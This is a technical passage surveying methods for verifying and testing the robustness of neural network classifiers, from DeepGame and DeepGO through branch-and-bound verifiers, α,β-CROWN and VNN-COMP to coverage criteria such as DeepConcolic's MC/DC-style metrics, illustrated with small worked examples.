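SafeCV also found the one-pixel traffic-light error described earlier. The network takes 37,632 numbers per image, and changing an average of 4.85 of them was enough to change the image's label. The search took about 0.3 seconds per image. Wicker and colleagues then took 500 images that the network had not classified as green and tried to change each label to green. They succeeded every time, with an average of 3.23 changes.

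They also printed an adversarial photograph of an Oxford traffic light and photographed the print from several angles and distances. YOLO, a widely used object detector, still mistook the light for things like ovens and microwaves. The test responded to researchers who had argued that camera movement makes adversarial examples harmless.

All of these results are upper bounds on the radius. The paper also proves that fully searching a sufficiently fine grid would rule out adversarial examples, but the game tree has roughly 1000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, nodes even for small images. Choosing the step size is also difficult because it depends on the smallest difference in confidence between any two inputs with different labels. In a continuous network, such inputs can be arbitrarily close together, so that difference shrinks to 0. Wu and colleagues avoid this by using the margin at each grid point instead.

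### The two-player game

Wu and colleagues kept the game and added a way to compute lower bounds. In their tool, DeepGame, one player picks a feature (a group of pixels) and the other changes a value within it by τ. To find the maximal safe radius, the players cooperate to reach the nearest adversarial example, so the game is just a way to organise a search.

The upper bound comes from Monte Carlo tree search. In each round, the program follows the tree down to a promising position, adds the possible next moves, and continues from each with random moves. If it finds an adversarial example closer to the original image than any before, the upper bound drops to that distance.

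The lower bound comes from A*, an algorithm for finding shortest paths. For each position, A* adds the distance already covered to an estimate of the distance still to go, and explores the position with the lowest total first. DeepGame uses the margin divided by K₁ + K₂ as its estimate. The label cannot change within that distance, so the estimate is never too high, and A* cannot skip the nearest adversarial example on the grid. Once A* has explored all positions up to some distance without finding an adversarial example, that distance becomes the new lower bound.

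Users can stop either search at any time and keep the best bound so far, but a round of tree search typically takes minutes, and a round of A* can take hours once the tree is large. The grid grows exponentially with the number of values that may change. For one MNIST digit, the published lower bound was 0.012 and the upper bound was 2.84, more than 200 times as large.

From the description of the algorithm, even the lower figure appears to be a bound for images on the grid, and the bound for all images is lower by half a cell diameter. For a 784-pixel digit, the corrected bound would be positive only if τ were below about 0.0009, less than a quarter of one brightness level. The 1.463 for the traffic sign needs the same kind of correction.

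DeepGame was better at finding adversarial examples. Wu and colleagues compared it with five other tools on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, counting only those the network had classified correctly. For this comparison they inflated the A* estimates to speed up the search, which meant it no longer gave a lower bound.

| Tool | MNIST: pixels changed | MNIST: seconds | CIFAR-10: pixels changed | CIFAR-10: seconds |
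|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

L0-TRE, another tool from the same research groups, did slightly better on CIFAR-10 and was much faster on both datasets.

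The players can also compete, in which case the first player chooses the features that make an adversarial example hardest to reach. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a cat. An attacker who can change pixels anywhere in the picture needs only two changes to alter the label, so the radius is 2 in L0 distance. An attacker confined to one feature needs three changes in the sky or the cat, four in the trees and five in the grass, so four changes to the grass alone are not enough.

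### Reachability by nested optimisation

*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) applies the sawtooth argument from the segment example directly. The paper's tool, DeepGO, computes the range of values that a function of the network's outputs can take over a box of inputs. If the function is the margin and its minimum is positive, the label stays the same throughout the box. A user can look for a lower bound on the radius by repeating this with larger boxes.

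When only one input changes, DeepGO evaluates the function at both ends and computes the lowest value that K allows between them. It then evaluates the function at the point where that value would occur, which in the segment example is x = 0.6 rather than the midpoint. Each new evaluation splits an interval in two and raises the lower bound, while the smallest value found so far is the upper bound. DeepGO stops when the two bounds are within a chosen tolerance.

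When several inputs change, DeepGO nests these searches. To find the minimum over x₁ and x₂, it searches over x₁ and runs a complete search over x₂ for each value of x₁ it tries. The errors from each level add up, but the number of evaluations multiplies, so at ten evaluations per level, plain nesting would need 10⁸ evaluations for eight pixels and 10⁷⁸⁴ for a whole MNIST digit. DeepGO reduces this number by considering all the open subproblems together and choosing the most promising one each time, but Ruan and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-complete in the number of inputs that change.

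The number of neurons affects DeepGO's running time much less than the number of inputs does, because DeepGO only evaluates the network and never encodes its ReLUs. On six small networks it took about five seconds on average, 36 times faster than a tool called SHERLOCK and nearly 100 times faster than Reluplex. The times for SHERLOCK and Reluplex came from another paper, which used a more powerful computer. But the six networks had only two inputs, which suits DeepGO.

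For a harder set of tests, Ruan and colleagues trained seven networks with 5 to 19 layers on MNIST digits reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. They chose four groups of eight pixels and let each pixel in a group take any value from 0 to 1. For one image of a 0, the first network's confidence in the right label started at 99.95% and stayed between 74.36% and 99.98%. No other label could exceed 25.64%, so the image was safe. No network was safe in every case. For an image of a 9 and one group of pixels, only two of the seven networks were safe, and in one of the others the confidence in the right label could fall to 1.8%.

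These certificates cover unlimited changes to eight pixels but no change to the other 188, so they don't cover even a slight brightening of the whole image.

### When the Lipschitz constant is too small

Underestimating K can make a lower bound false. In the segment example, suppose the true constant is 4, not 2. The margin could then fall from 0.7 at the midpoint to −0.3 at x = 0.75 and rise again to 0.6 at the end. The three evaluations would be the same, so the calculation with K = 2 would wrongly give a margin of at least 0.15 where the network gives the wrong label. Adversarial examples already found remain valid, so the upper bound on the radius is unaffected.

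DeepGO can underestimate the Lipschitz constant K. To save time, it can estimate K by multiplying the steepest slope found so far between neighbouring points by a safety factor above 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this does not affect convergence, because the points eventually fill the whole interval. Any real run stops before then, so it may miss a narrow, steep dip between two points. Wu and colleagues assume that K is known and suggest DeepGO as one way to estimate it. A radius computed with such an estimate is no longer proven, because the game method, as Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe it, requires K to be an overestimate.

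Weng and colleagues proposed a more elaborate estimate, CLEVER, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). It measures how steep the margin is at random points near the input. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest values and takes the distribution's upper end as its estimate of K, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). CLEVER works on networks that classify large photographs.

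Goodfellow objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) that the resulting safe distance can be too large, so it is not a lower bound. Random samples can miss a network's slopes. A staircase function, for example, is flat at almost every point, so samples suggest that its output hardly changes, although it jumps at each step. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) argues that a known technique for attacking networks with hidden slopes solves this problem, and tests it on Goodfellow's staircase. The technique handles that example, but a sample can still miss the steepest point. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* accordingly lists CLEVER among methods with statistical guarantees and notes its "soundness problem".

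### Certificates for video

*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) extended the game to networks that classify short clips. It measures changes in optical flow, the apparent movement of each pixel from one frame to the next, rather than in pixel brightness. The first player picks the flow between two frames, and the second changes values within it. A* again supplies the lower bound, while a gradient-based search replaces tree search for the upper bound.

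For a clip of a hammer throw, the lower bound on the maximal safe radius reached 52.95 after 1,000 rounds of A*, and the upper bound was 5,670.31 after 20 rounds of the gradient search. Both are L2 distances between flows, so they can't be compared with the figures for still images. At the upper bound, the network classified the clip as front crawl with 99.86% confidence. Computing the gradients alone took about 30 minutes per frame.

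The certificate also has a gap, because the condition on the step size refers to distances between videos, while the grid consists of flows. Wu and Kwiatkowska acknowledge that the relation between the two depends on how the software computes the flow, but they do not work it out. Without it, a user cannot tell whether the grid is fine enough.

### Small rotations

A large radius measured in pixel values can still exclude a small rotation. Rotating a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, by 6 degrees around its centre on a black background moves the five pixels at each end one place sideways, after rounding to whole pixels. Ten pixels go from white to black and ten from black to white, so the L2 distance is √20, or about 4.5. This is more than the *upper* bound for the MNIST digit (2.84) or the traffic sign (about 3). For an image with a radius that small, no certified radius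 could include the rotation, even if the network classified the rotated image correctly.

The Oxford group set out to cover changes of viewpoint, among other changes. Kwiatkowska's 2018 lecture abstract, *Safety Verification for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, lists scratches, camera angle and lighting as changes that should not affect a label. Lighting is the easiest of these for the game method. Wu and Kwiatkowska brightened whole frames of the hammer-throw clip and computed a safe distance of 548.68 for that change. They say the method would need an extension to handle rotations and mirror images, for example one that uses symmetries of the network. Kwiatkowska and Zhang still listed geometric changes as an open challenge in 2023.

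One can also measure the change in degrees of rotation instead of pixels. Rotating an image traces a path with a single parameter, the angle, so the three-point argument from the segment example would apply if one could prove an upper bound on how fast the margin changes per degree.

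## Bounding a network's outputs and splitting the problem

DeepGO and DeepGame evaluate a network at chosen points and need a Lipschitz constant to bound its outputs between those points. A verifier doesn't need that constant if it uses the weights to calculate the range of values each neuron can take over the whole region. If the range for the final output stays on the required side of a threshold, the property holds for every input in the region.

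The small network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang is enough to show how this works. Its first output is

y₁ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), where z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose both inputs range from −1 to 1 and the task is to prove that y₁ never exceeds 6.5. This is true because y₁ reaches at most 6, at the input (1, −1), but a verifier has to prove the bound without being given this maximum.

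### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, passes the lowest and highest possible values through the network one layer at a time. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so z₁ and z₂ lie between 0 and 2. This gives z₁ + 3z₂ an upper bound of 2 + 3 × 2 = 8, which is more than 6.5, so the proof fails.

The bound is too high because z₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and z₂ only at (1, −1), so no single input does both. The intervals don't capture how the two neurons depend on the same inputs. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

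### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps some of that information by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of constants. Suppose a ReLU receives a value h between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Its output a then satisfies

αh ≤ a ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. A ReLU like this is unstable, because its input can have either sign. If the sign is known, the ReLU is stable: it returns either h or 0, and the verifier can treat it exactly.

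In the small network l is −2 and u is 2, so the upper line is 1 + h/2. This gives

- z₁ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2
- z₂ ≤ 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2
- z₁ + 3z₂ ≤ 4 + 2x₁ − x₂

The last expression has a maximum of 7, at (1, −1). That is better than 8 but still not enough. All of the remaining error comes from z₁. At (1, −1) the input to the first ReLU is 0, so its true output is 0, but the line allows 1. The line for z₂ is exact at that point.

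The choice of α affects the lower bound a verifier computes. With α = 0 for both ReLUs, z₁ + 3z₂ is at least 0. With α = 1, the lower bound is 4x₁ − 2x₂, which has a minimum of −6. Both bounds are valid, so a program can try many values of α and keep the highest bound.

### Mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer encoding describes the ReLU exactly, using an extra variable δ₁ that must be either 0 or 1:

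- z₁ ≥ 0 and z₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂
- z₁ ≤ 2δ₁
- z₁ ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 2(1 − δ₁)

These constraints force z₁ to be 0 if δ₁ is 0, and to equal x₁ + x₂ if δ₁ is 1. With the same constraints for z₂, a general-purpose optimisation program can find the true maximum of 6 and prove the property. Kwiatkowska and Zhang encode their network, which has four ReLUs, with three binary variables, because the ReLU applied to z₁ + 3z₂ never receives a negative value and so doesn't need one.

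The exact encoding is closely related to the linear relaxation. If δ₁ can be any number from 0 to 1, the two upper limits on z₁ meet at 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is the upper line from before. The false maximum of 7 has δ₁ = ½, as if the ReLU were half switched on. Without the whole-number requirement, the problem would be an ordinary linear program, which solvers handle quickly, but enforcing it generally means they have to consider cases.

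### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits the problem into two cases, according to the sign of the value entering one unstable ReLU. Fixing the sign lets the verifier represent that ReLU exactly, and it then computes new linear bounds for each case.

| Case | Upper bound on z₁ + 3z₂ | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 4 + 2x₁ − x₂ | 7 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 3 + 2.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | 6 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 3 + 1.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ | 6 |
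| x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 1 + 3.5x₁ − 2.5x₂ | 7 |
| x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 1 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 2 |

Splitting on the sign of x₁ + x₂ proves the property in one step, since the bound is 6 in both cases. Splitting on x₁ − x₂ still leaves a bound of 7 in one case, because that ReLU's line was already exact at the worst point. The verifier would then have to split that case again.

It could also split the input region instead of a ReLU. Cutting the square in half at x₁ = 0 lowers the bound to 6.67 in the worse half, which is not enough. Cutting that half again at x₂ = 0 gives a bound of exactly 6.5.

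For each subproblem, the full procedure is:

1. Compute a bound. If it proves the property for this subproblem, discard the subproblem.
2. Evaluate the network at one or more points. If one of them breaks the property, stop and report it as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, split the subproblem and repeat.

If the claim had been that y₁ never exceeds 5.5, step 2 would have refuted it by evaluating the network at (1, −1). When the verifier splits on ReLUs, the procedure must end, because once every ReLU has a fixed sign, the remaining problem is linear and the bound is exact.

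### The Oxford framework

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that several seemingly different verifiers were all forms of branch and bound. They differ in how they pick the next subproblem, how they split it and how they compute bounds. Reluplex, for example, splits a ReLU that it has repaired too often. Its relaxation requires only that a ReLU's output be at least 0, at least its input and at most u. On the small network, that gives a bound of 8, the same as interval arithmetic. Another verifier, Planet, uses the tighter upper line but has no rule for deciding which ReLU to split first.

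The group then looked for better choices with BaBSB, a verifier that splits the input region. For each input, it computes quick, rough bounds for the two halves that a cut would produce, then makes the cut whose worse half has the best bound. It also recomputes the relaxation for every subproblem, whereas Planet builds it only once.

On 188 properties of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, BaBSB solved 98.4% within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3% within two hours. BaBSB reached Reluplex's final score in about a hundredth of the time. It took longer per subproblem (1.81 seconds against 0.30) but had far fewer to solve. Choosing the cut carefully, rather than always halving the longest side, reduced the number of subproblems about tenfold. Some of BaBSB's advantage may have come from software, because the Oxford verifiers used the commercial solver Gurobi and Reluplex used a free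 one that may have been slower.

The experiments also showed that properties that hold only by a small margin are much harder to prove. The same is true of the small network, where proving that y₁ stays below 7.5 takes no splits, but proving that it stays below 6.5 takes at least one.

Digit images have 784 inputs, compared with five for ACAS Xu networks, so trying a cut along each one takes a lot of computation. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) therefore introduced BaBSR, which splits ReLUs instead of inputs. It uses one backward pass through the network to estimate how much splitting each unstable ReLU would improve the bound.

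Bunel and colleagues tested BaBSR on two digit classifiers with 1,226 and 4,804 ReLUs, which they had trained to resist small changes. Reluplex and Planet solved none of the easier properties within the 100-second limit. BaBSR did best overall, but a mixed-integer solver slightly beat it on the hardest properties of the smaller network. Bunel and colleagues suspect that the scores become unreliable after many splits. BaBSR also did badly on artificial networks whose neurons were strongly correlated.

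The score can favour the wrong split even on the small network. Since that network has no biases, a ReLU's score is the height of its upper line at h = 0 multiplied by its weight in the next layer. The scores are 1 for z₁ and 3 for z₂, so BaBSR would split on x₁ − x₂ first, which leaves the bound at 7. The score measures how loose a relaxation can be, but the looseness of z₂ has no effect at the input that determines the bound.

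### Dual bounds on graphics processors

BaBSR's main bottleneck was the linear program it solved for each subproblem. On the larger digit classifier, each program took more than two seconds, so a one-hour limit allowed fewer than 1,800 subproblems. In *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) replaced the general-purpose solver with a method that obtained similar bounds in much less time.

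The idea is to break the problem into pieces that share variables, give each piece its own copy of those variables, and charge a price when the copies disagree. In the small network, let z₁ and z₂ each have a separate copy of the inputs. With no price, z₁ can use (1, 1) and z₂ can use (1, −1), and the bound is 8. Now subtract p times x₂ from the first piece, and add p times x₂ to the second. If the two copies agree, the terms cancel, so the total is a valid upper bound for every p. With the upper lines from before, the pieces become

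- 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 − px₂
- 3 + 3(x₁ − x₂)/2 + px₂

For p = 0.25 their largest values are 1.75 and 5.75, which add up to 7.5. For p = 0.5 they are 1.5 and 5.5, which add up to 7, the same as the linear relaxation. The Oxford method makes its copies at the joins between layers rather than at the inputs, but it adjusts multipliers such as p in the same way. A program can stop at any time and still have a valid bound. The calculations resemble an ordinary pass through the network, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle hundreds of subproblems at once.

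In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) built a complete verifier, BaDNB, around these bounds. BaDNB also improves on BaBSR's splitting rule by using quickly computed scores only to shortlist ReLUs, then computing quick bounds for the two cases that splitting each candidate would create. On the small network, with both ReLUs on the shortlist, it would compare a worst case of 6 with a worst case of 7 and make the right split.

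The group tested it on image classifiers for CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of properties that each verifier failed to prove or disprove within an hour.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaDNB, on a GPU | 7% | 4% | 0% | 4.9% | 14.3% |
| BaBSR with dual bounds, on a GPU | 20% | 10% | 3% | 22.0% | 33.9% |
| BaBSR with Gurobi | 25% | 17% | 7% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
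| Mixed-integer solver | 57% | 38% | 25% | 25.6% | 37.5% |

On the Deep network, BaDNB took 10.5 seconds on average, compared with 783 for BaBSR with Gurobi. The GPU explains only part of the gain, since BaBSR with dual bounds ran on the same GPU and still took 207 seconds. When De Palma and colleagues used only the quick, rough bounds, BaBSR had to process far more subproblems and timed out on more than half of the properties for each of the first three networks.

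These percentages do not describe typical images. For the first three networks, the dataset's creators chose each perturbation size so that the problem would be neither trivial nor hopeless. The networks in the last two columns were trained with a method designed to make classifiers robust, and tested at the same perturbation size ε used in training.

The usual relaxation cannot give a bound below 7 on the small network without splitting, even with a faster solver. Researchers call this limit the convex barrier. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) used a tighter relaxation from Anderson and colleagues, which considers each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. For z₁ it adds two constraints, z₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ and z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂. The second forces z₁ to be 0 at (1, −1), and the bound on y₁ drops to 6 without splitting.

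The drawback is that a neuron with n inputs can have 2ⁿ − 2 extra constraints, or roughly 10²³⁶ for a neuron connected to all 784 pixels of a digit image. De Palma and colleagues avoid listing them all. One of their two solvers keeps only a small set of constraints and adds to it as needed, since a program can quickly find the constraint that a candidate solution violates most.

### α,β-CROWN and the verification competition

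Today's leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and has the structure that the Oxford group described. The α refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which the verifier improves step by step on a GPU. The β part adds the conditions created by each split, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, to the bound calculation. For smaller networks, the verifier can also use a mixed-integer encoding.

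α,β-CROWN took first place in the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. NeuralSAT from George Mason University came second and the French verifier PyRAT third, out of seven ranked tools. Both of them also use ideas from this section: PyRAT splits inputs or ReLUs, and NeuralSAT combines overestimates of the outputs with techniques from SMT solvers.

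The organisers set 25 groups of problems, called benchmarks. Each benchmark's proposer chose the time limits for its problems, which could total at most six hours. A benchmark with 100 problems could allow an average of 3.6 minutes for each. Each team chose from three types of rented machine of equal cost, the most recent of which had a GPU with 24 GB of memory. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150.

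| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | about 150,000 |

A network with many parameters is not always hard to verify. The biggest lattice network has 67 million parameters but only two inputs. VGG16 is the same type of network that DLV examined in 2017, and here the verifiers have to account for every unit. However, some VGG16 problems allow changes to only one pixel while others allow changes to the whole image, so the network's size alone gives little idea of what a proof covers.

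The vision transformers better show how hard modern designs are to verify. A transformer is the type of network behind large language models, and its layers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, deliberately kept the networks small, with two or three layers and three attention heads. The networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The allowed change is one brightness level out of 255, and the time limit is 100 seconds. The team also removed problems that a simple attack or a basic bound could settle, so a verifier's score doesn't measure the share of ordinary images it could certify.

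*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the leading verifiers complement each other, so the one that places first in a competition is not necessarily the best on every problem. In one category of the 2022 competition, for instance, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many problems that the other could not. A user with a difficult problem may therefore benefit from running several verifiers.

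Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced the competition's seventh edition for July 2026 in Lisbon, with broadly similar procedures. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to run the leading verifier from MATLAB, a commercial engineering package, starting with the first release of 2026.

### Why the worst case stays exponential

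Katz and colleagues' proof that the problem is NP-complete applies to all of these verifiers. A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take the numbers 3, 5 and 9, and ask whether some of them add up to 13. Give a network one input between 0 and 1 for each number, and let its output be

y = |3x₁ + 5x₂ + 9x₃ − 13| + min(x₁, 1 − x₁) + min(x₂, 1 − x₂) + min(x₃, 1 − x₃).

ReLUs can compute every part of this, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) and, for x between 0 and 1, min(x, 1 − x) = x − ReLU(2x − 1). The output y is never negative, and it is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1 and the chosen numbers add up to 13. Proving that y is always positive is therefore the same as proving that no selection adds up to 13, which is true here.

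The linear relaxation cannot show this without splitting, because it allows each of the last three terms to be 0 for any input, and fractional inputs such as x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.2 and x₃ = 1 make the first term 0 as well. Three numbers give only eight selections to check, but 300 large numbers give 2³⁰⁰. A verifier that was fast on every network would provide a fast method for every such list, and nobody knows one.

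Better hardware does little to change this. If every additional ReLU doubles the number of cases, a computer that is 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more ReLUs in the same time. The improvements from Oxford and elsewhere avoid most of the cases on the networks that people want to verify, but they aren't guaranteed to do so on a new network.

In practice, the difficulty of verification depends mainly on the number of unstable ReLUs, which varies with the region as well as the network. If each input of the small network can move by at most 0.1 around (1, 0), then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both stay between 0.8 and 1.2. Every ReLU is stable, and the verifier can compute the exact range of y₁, from 3.4 to 4.6, without splitting. Over the full square from −1 to 1, both ReLUs in the first layer are unstable. A verifier may therefore certify an image quickly for a small ε but run out of time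 on the same image when ε is slightly larger.

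## Evidence short of worst-case proof: test coverage, proportions and failure probability

A verifier may run out of time without proving anything, or it may find a counterexample, which shows only that at least one input in the region fails. The Liverpool and Oxford groups have therefore also worked on evidence weaker than a worst-case proof. They measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network, what share of a region gets the right output, how likely a network with uncertain weights is to be safe, and how often a classifier will fail in use.

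A classifier with a single ReLU is enough to compare these measures. It takes a number x between −1 and 1, computes the margin 0.9 − ReLU(x), and gives label A if the margin is positive and label B otherwise. If A is the correct label for the whole interval, the classifier is wrong from x = 0.9 upwards, so it is not locally robust on the interval.

### Test coverage

Software engineers use coverage to judge how much of a program their tests have exercised. The simplest measure is the share of statements that ran at least once. Guidance for the most critical aircraft software uses a stricter measure that NASA developed, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Under MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c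 ≠ 4", which needs four tests:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 are enough to make each condition, and the decision, true once and false once. But they change all three conditions at once, so they don't show which ones affect the decision. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in a, tests 3 and 4 only in b, and tests 1 and 4 only in c, and the decision changes each time.

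A neural network has no such decisions in its code, so researchers first tried measuring neuron coverage, the share of hidden neurons that at least one test activates. High coverage is very easy to reach. In Kwiatkowska and Zhang's small network, the single input (1, 0) activates all four hidden neurons and gives 100% coverage. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes an experiment in which 25 random digit images brought a real classifier close to 100%.

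Sun and colleagues, who worked at Oxford, Liverpool and the British defence laboratory Dstl, proposed coverage criteria closer to MC/DC. They treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. Each requirement concerns one pair of neurons in neighbouring layers and takes two inputs to meet. In the table, a neuron changes sign if the number entering its ReLU is negative for one of the two inputs but not for the other.

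| Criterion | Earlier layer | Later neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Only the chosen neuron changes sign | Changes sign |
| Sign-value | Only the chosen neuron changes sign | Keeps its sign, but its value changes a lot |
| Value-sign | The chosen neuron's value changes, but no neuron changes sign | Changes sign |
| Value-value | The chosen neuron's value changes, but no neuron changes sign | Keeps its sign, but its value changes a lot |

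The user decides how large a change in value must be to count. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the value to at least double for sign-value coverage and to grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage.

For example, the inputs (1, 0) and (0.49, 0.51) meet the sign-sign requirement for the pair z₂ and z₄ in the small network. The number entering z₂ falls from 1 to −0.02, z₁ stays at 1, and the number entering z₄ falls from 1 to −1. No two inputs can meet the requirement for z₁ and z₃ or for z₂ and z₃, because the number entering z₃ is never negative. Sign-sign coverage of the four pairs between the hidden layers therefore cannot exceed 50%, and a low score may be due to the network rather than poor tests.

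### Concolic testing

Random inputs rarely meet such specific requirements. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, borrowed a technique from software testing that alternates between running a program on concrete inputs and reasoning about it symbolically (hence "concolic"). Their tool, DeepConcolic, works roughly as follows:

1. Run the network on the existing tests and list the requirements that remain unmet.
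2. Choose an unmet requirement and the existing test that comes closest to meeting it.
3. Copy that test's pattern of ReLU signs, flip the signs that the requirement needs, and look for the nearest input that produces the new pattern.
4. Add this input to the tests and repeat.

Step 3 can be a linear program because the pattern fixes the signs of the ReLUs involved. In the small network, solving it would lead from (1, 0) to (0.49, 0.51). Finally, the tool looks for adversarial examples by comparing each test with the nearest image whose correct label is known.

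On MNIST, DeepConcolic reached 97.6% neuron coverage using L∞ distance, compared with 81% to 83% for an earlier tool, DeepXplore. But DeepXplore finished in seconds, while Sun and colleagues let their own tool run for up to 12 hours.

DeepConcolic also searched for pairs of inputs between which the output changes steeply. For one digit, the steepest of a million random pairs had a slope of 3.23, but DeepConcolic found a pair with a slope of 10.38. A Lipschitz constant estimated from the random pairs would therefore have been less than a third of the true value. DeepGO's and CLEVER's estimates could also be too low.

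In the MC/DC study, Sun and colleagues trained ten digit classifiers with at least 97% accuracy. Their tests reached 86.7% to 100% sign-sign coverage, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial. For VGG16, they sampled 2,000 pairs of neuron groups and used a gradient-based search instead of linear programs. Depending on group size, 10.5% to 14.6% of the resulting tests were adversarial.

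Every adversarial example found this way is a real failure. Sun and colleagues also suggest that a network with high coverage and few adversarial examples among its tests is robust, but the one-ReLU classifier shows that this doesn't follow. Tests at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5 cover both states of its only ReLU, and the classifier gives both inputs label A. These tests meet the strictest criterion that Sun and colleagues discuss, which requires one test for every possible pattern of ReLU signs and is impractical for real networks. The classifier is still wrong at x = 0.95, because the margin is linear within each pattern of signs and can cross zero there.

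### Whether coverage tracks faults

High coverage might still be a useful sign in practice if tests with higher coverage tended to reveal more errors. But a larger test set nearly always covers more, so the rise in coverage that early studies found when they added adversarial examples does not by itself show this. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the problem with KMNC, a metric that divides each neuron's range into 1,000 sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. For one classifier, 5,000 ordinary images gave 58.53% coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

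Chen and colleagues then fixed the size of the test sets and varied the share of adversarial inputs. They built hundreds of test sets for nine combinations of network and dataset, and measured how closely coverage followed that share. KMNC had at least a moderate positive correlation in only 3.45% of cases and a negative one in 44.83%. The best of the five neuron-based metrics, which counts neurons pushed above their highest value in training, had a moderate positive correlation in 17.24%. When the test sets held only ordinary inputs, no metric had even a moderate correlation with the share of errors.

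The MC/DC-style criteria took too long to compute for the main study. In a small additional experiment, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.54 for sign-sign coverage, so more coverage went with fewer faults. One small experiment isn't conclusive, but DeepConcolic's results don't suggest that tests generated for stricter criteria find more faults either. On MNIST with L∞ distances, 13.93% of its tests for neuron coverage were adversarial, compared with 0.02% of its tests for sign-sign coverage. This comparison is rough because the two runs started from different images and the sign-sign run covered only some of the neurons.

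*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven coverage metrics with fault detection in 210 configurations and also concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) offers an explanation: a test set may cover many neurons simply because it has the same biases as the training data. For example, if no training image showed a road sign in snow, the network may have no neuron that responds to snow, so omitting snow from the test set may not lower its coverage.

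Coverage also seems to be a weak guide to faults in language models. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several coverage criteria on transformers in *Antidote or Placebo?*. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise. Using coverage to guide the search for adversarial inputs produced slightly more of them (4.56% according to the abstract, 3.35% according to the introduction). Coverage did better as a measure of variety, behaving as hoped in 26 of 33 configurations for one kind of diversity and 30 of 33 for another. A tester can reasonably use it to notice that a test set is too uniform, but not to estimate how many faults are left.

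### What share of a region is safe

A yes-or-no verdict is the same whether one input in a region is bad or half of them are. Preimage approximation distinguishes these cases by working backwards from an output requirement to its preimage, the set of all inputs in the region that satisfy it. For the one-ReLU classifier and label A, the preimage runs from −1 to 0.9, which is 95% of the interval.

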